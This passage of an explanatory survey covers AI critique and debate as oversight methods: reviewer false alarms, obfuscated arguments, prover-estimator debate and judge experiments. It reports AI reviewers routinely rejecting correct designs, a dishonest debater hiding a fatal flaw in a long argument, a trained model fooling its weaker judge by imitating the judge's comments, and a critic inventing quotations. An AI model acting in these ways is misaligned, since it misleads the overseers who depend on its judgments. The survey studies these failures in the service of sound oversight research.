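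Recent critics find many real errors, but false alarms are a serious problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on hardware designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change. Tests with artificial bugs overstated the reviewers' ability because they did not reveal the kinds of defect the reviewers missed.

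False alarms do less harm if a reviewer can safely ignore the minor ones. *PRISM* (2026) reports hallucination rates of about 3.6% and 16.2% for two systems that review scientific papers, and all the invented flaws were minor. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an AI model reviewing another model's work labelled 70.0% of its correct findings "Major" or "Critical", but also 54.7% of its false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real defects that the scoring didn't count, but a person who read only the complaints labelled serious would still have to deal with many doubtful ones.

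*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that the main difficulty in scientific review has moved from producing criticisms to deciding which ones are right. It cites research on papers from Nature-family journals, where AI reviewers noticed problems that people had missed but were too critical of minor points. In the screening example, a critic might object that the reply ignores how rare the disease is. A reviewer who would never have noticed the omission could then check the objection by counting. Critique helps most when an error is hard to notice but easy to confirm once pointed out.

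AI models sometimes give in to criticism when they were right. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, had models answer scientific questions and then respond to feedback. Qwen3-max's accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8%, so the feedback spoiled more answers than it repaired. Xu and colleagues then trained two smaller models with these rewards:

| Before feedback | After feedback | Reward |
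|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The smaller model's average accuracy after feedback rose from 38% to 51% across chemistry, biology and earth science. But the feedback contained only doubt, approval or a neutral request to check, with no scientific reasons, so the experiment tested resistance to pressure more than the ability to weigh a real objection.

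### Arguing in front of a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

In recursive debate, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge then only has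 to check which version is installed.

A debate that narrows to one disputed claim can miss an error in how true claims fit together. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests in which people debated and judged, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could make only correct claims and still leave a misleading impression. The rules required the honest debater to pick one claim to dispute, but none of the claims was false.

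To solve this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims support. In the screening example, the honest debater could accept all four claims, dispute that they justify treatment, and take the judge through the counts. The debate then covers whether the claims support the answer, which a claim checker doesn't examine. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the added question led judges to the right answer, and the judge still has to follow the argument about how the claims combine.

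### When neither debater can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a fatal error. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

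Suppose that one step in 100 is bad and the judge checks five at random. The chance of finding the bad step is 5/100, or 5%. If the judge began by thinking a sound argument and one with a single bad step equally likely, five clean checks would raise the chance that the argument is sound only to:

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

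Such arguments are fairly easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first fails. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, which gives four claims, only one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

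Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile, so a judge couldn't reject an argument just for being complicated. Sometimes the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

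Decomposition has the same problem even when no debate is involved. A system can divide a question into subquestions that it can't answer reliably, and the decomposition may look good until someone checks the whole tree of subquestions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by no longer requiring the honest side to find the bad step. One system, the prover, divides its argument into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives probabilities for the sub-claims that account for how they depend on each other. The prover then chooses a sub-claim, labels its probability too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim again. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly.

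Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in a round is:

reward = direction × (result − estimator's probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover says "too low", −1 if it says "too high", and 0 if it accepts the figure. In the last round, the result is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, it is calculated from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of sub-claims, so the prover can also gain from inconsistencies.

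Suppose the 100 steps form ten groups of ten, and neither system knows which group contains the bad step. The estimator says that each group has a 90% chance of being sound, but that exactly one is faulty, so the conclusion is false. To keep the example simple, let a person judge a whole group. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

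0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing on average from hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover. This requires few sub-claims per round, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false answers, and ten sub-claims already have 1,024 combinations.

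An honest prover also has to be able to win, which takes two further assumptions. It must know the answers to all the sub-questions in its own argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't easily overturn the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one sub-claim's answer is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, if two-thirds of studies favour a drug, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of error, there could always be a wrong step somewhere.

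The method rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, because it can't distinguish them from fragile false ones. This is cautious, but it could rule out good arguments that depend on one crucial step. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many debates, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular answer.

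The theory deals with false sub-claims better than with true ones that are combined badly, because it takes the rule for combining answers as given. In the screening example, the estimator could correctly give all four claims a high probability, and the error would be in the rule that turns them into advice. The debaters could make that rule another claim to judge, but the method also assumes that the person's final judgement is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work.

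### Do weaker judges do better with help?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions with the help of a 2023 chatbot whose initial answers were right for exactly three of them. Participants knew the chatbot was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the chatbot's initial answer.

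Participants overcame 72 of the 192 wrong initial answers, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the right ones. Because right answers were three times as common, participants lost more correct answers than they gained. Only some of the 72 successes came from good judgement. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information. In 20, the chatbot itself supported the right answer during the conversation.

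Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, not a significant difference overall, but they did significantly better when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In a second study, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A later experiment had people judge full debates by a much stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser that was assigned one side left it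 at about 50%.

The improvement is real, but the final score is low for a choice between two answers. The debate group started ten points below the adviser group and finished only nine points above it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the sample. Some judges also answered a question about a different part of the same topic, which is close to a transfer question. They scored 58.4% on it, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

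Results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no mistaken belief to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier experiment on controversial factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Human judges reached 70.1% with debate.

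*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses coding and logic problems to suggest why debate helps in some cases and not others. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings of models where debate didn't help, the judges checked much less after seeing a critique. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

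Debate can be used to train a model as well as to help a judge assess finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that imitated the judge's comments. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

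The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise won by writing more. That limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

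### What counted as an error in these tests?

Most of these experiments measured whether judges chose the right final answer. Carro and colleagues paired a true statement with a false one, and the questions in *Confirmation bias* had one right and one wrong option. The results therefore don't show whether such help would let a judge find the error in an answer like the screening reply.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if its final number was right, so a judge that followed the instructions would not reward a critic for exposing the reasoning. Noticing a mistake also made the judge's task harder, because the judge then had to work out the right number itself.

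*FindTheFlaws* comes closer to testing conceptual errors, because Recchia and colleagues collected experts' explanations of what was wrong as well as verdicts. They then measured how well other experts could find the same flaws without help:

| Material | Flawed items that experts recognised | Flaws that they correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| AI answers to hard medical exam questions | 44% | 34% |
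| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 92% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for wrong reasons | Not measured | 26% |

The two rows about programs suggest that a flaw is much harder to find when the conclusion is right. The AI models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, had the same difficulty. But the programmers often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the apparent misses may be reasonable differences of opinion. An AI model decided whether two explanations matched, and it may also have made mistakes.

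For the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments, experts had to flag sentences that were illogical, seemed untrue, or "seemed true but misleading", so the collection probably includes some conceptual errors made of true claims. But Recchia and colleagues labelled all these faults "flawed" and scored the arguments one sentence at a time. Their results can't show how often anyone caught a true but misleading sentence, or an argument whose sentences were all acceptable but didn't support its conclusion.
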